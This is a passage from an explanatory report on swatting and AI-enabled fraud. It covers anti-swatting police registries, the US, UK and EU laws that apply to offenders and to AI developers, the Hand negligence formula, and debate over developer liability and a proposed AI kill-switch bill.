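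### Lists of people at risk

In 2018 Seattle's police began letting residents who feared swatting register their addresses. Fortune (2018) reported that the service reused software the city already had, so residents at first had to sign up as if they were companies. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Seattle police launch anti-swatting registration*, call takers send officers and check the list at the same time. Officers still go to a registered address, but they know about the swatting risk before they arrive.

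One case suggests that warning police can help, though it can't show how often warnings prevent harm. An author in the Seattle area had told police about appearing on a website that listed swatting targets. A few months after a false call targeted the author's home, someone made another about an event where the author was speaking. Crosscut (2020) reported that officers surrounded the building, treating the call as serious but unconfirmed.

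Some live-streamers worried that the swatting registry could expose them. Vice reported that a private company holds the entries, so public records requests can't reach them, but a hacker could still steal them. A registry also can't protect people who don't expect to be targets, and an emergency at a registered address may be real. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight — Swatting Registries* advises election offices to give police the addresses of polling places and officials at high risk. A bill to set up a registry, introduced in July 2026, is before a US House committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9887* (2026).

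### What the law punishes

Most of the relevant laws apply to the person who misuses a tool, whether or not the tool uses AI. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on phone calls, so robocallers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The law also bars artificial-voice calls to emergency lines unless there is an emergency, so the ruling appears to cover a swatter's use of an AI voice.

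The United States has no federal crime called swatting. Smith reports that prosecutors use other laws, such as those on interstate threats, wire fraud and conspiracy, and the Torswats sentence was based on the law against threats. A pending bill would make it a crime to intentionally give false information that could reasonably be expected to cause an emergency response. The penalty would be up to five years in prison, or 20 if someone is seriously injured and life if someone dies, according to the policy-tracking service PRIA. Congress Docket's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the Senate version since its introduction on 9 January 2025, and the House version has the same status.

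Critics of such bills have raised free-speech and privacy objections, and some fear that people could face charges for reporting a crime that turns out not to have happened. The word "intentionally" should protect honest callers, including a parent fooled by a cloned voice.

State laws on swatting vary. In Washington State, it is a crime to knowingly make a false report that is likely to cause an emergency response, according to the Seattle Police Department's *False Reporting / Swatting* (2021). Oregon's senate has passed a bill to raise the penalties when swatting causes serious injury or death, according to *Rep. Edwards: Swatting crackdown bill passes*.

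Unauthorised access to computers is already a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and a 2013 EU directive also covers it. Someone who orders an agent to break into a company therefore cannot escape liability by blaming the agent. The UK can also prosecute impersonators for fraud, and hoaxers under a 1977 law on false bomb reports.

Enforcing a law is harder than writing it, particularly when the offender is abroad. In September 2026 the US House passed a bill that would let local police spend existing federal grants on financial fraud cases, including analysts and tools for tracing cryptocurrency, according to *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026).

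### Whether the law reaches the developer

Some laws also apply to the company that made the tool, but they usually require more than a customer's crime.

| Law | What it asks of the maker |
|---|---|
| US robocall ruling, 2024 | Nothing merely for making the voice; the duty falls mainly on the caller |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Not to supply a tool intending it for an offence, or believing that an offence is likely |
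| EU directive on attacks against information systems, 2013 | Not to supply programs designed mainly for hacking, with the intention that someone use them for it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | To mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it; for the most capable general-purpose models, to assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | To compensate people for injury and some other damage from defective software |

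The British and European offences apply readily to a company that sells a chatbot built for fraud or hacking. They are hard to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, which knows that some customers will commit crimes but expects most to use the model lawfully.

The AI Act imposes duties before any crime takes place. Its rules on marking synthetic audio were generally due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to give existing systems more time. The product liability rules will cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and they don't reduce the maker's liability merely because a third party helped cause the damage. But they don't cover purely financial losses, so they would do little for someone tricked by a voice clone into sending money.

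In the United States, a victim would usually have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. American courts sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case, under which someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the chance of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a voice-cloning company could check speakers' consent for $1 million a year, and this would remove a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $50 million fraud. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so leaving out the check would be negligent. If the check also cost honest users $6 million a year in lost time and refused service, its total cost would be $7 million, and leaving it out would not be negligent.

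Supporters of liability argue that developers can see misuse that victims can't, and can often prevent it more cheaply. Offenders may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. If developers never bear the losses, they have less reason to spend money on safeguards that also annoy customers. For example, most of the voice-cloning services that Consumer Reports assessed lacked consent checks, a known precaution.

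Opponents of developer liability reply that the criminal chose to cause the harm, and that makers of phones and cars aren't liable for every crime their customers commit. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing services that the group behind it used. Broad liability could also push developers to refuse legitimate security work and monitor users more closely, and it might discourage open-weight models altogether.

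These objections are strong against making developers pay for all misuse, but weaker against a narrower duty to take established precautions and act on clear warnings. California's suit against OpenAI may clarify what courts expect of developers. It concerns the company's own testing, though, so it won't settle who should pay when a customer misuses a model.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop a model running on its developer's computers, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight model.
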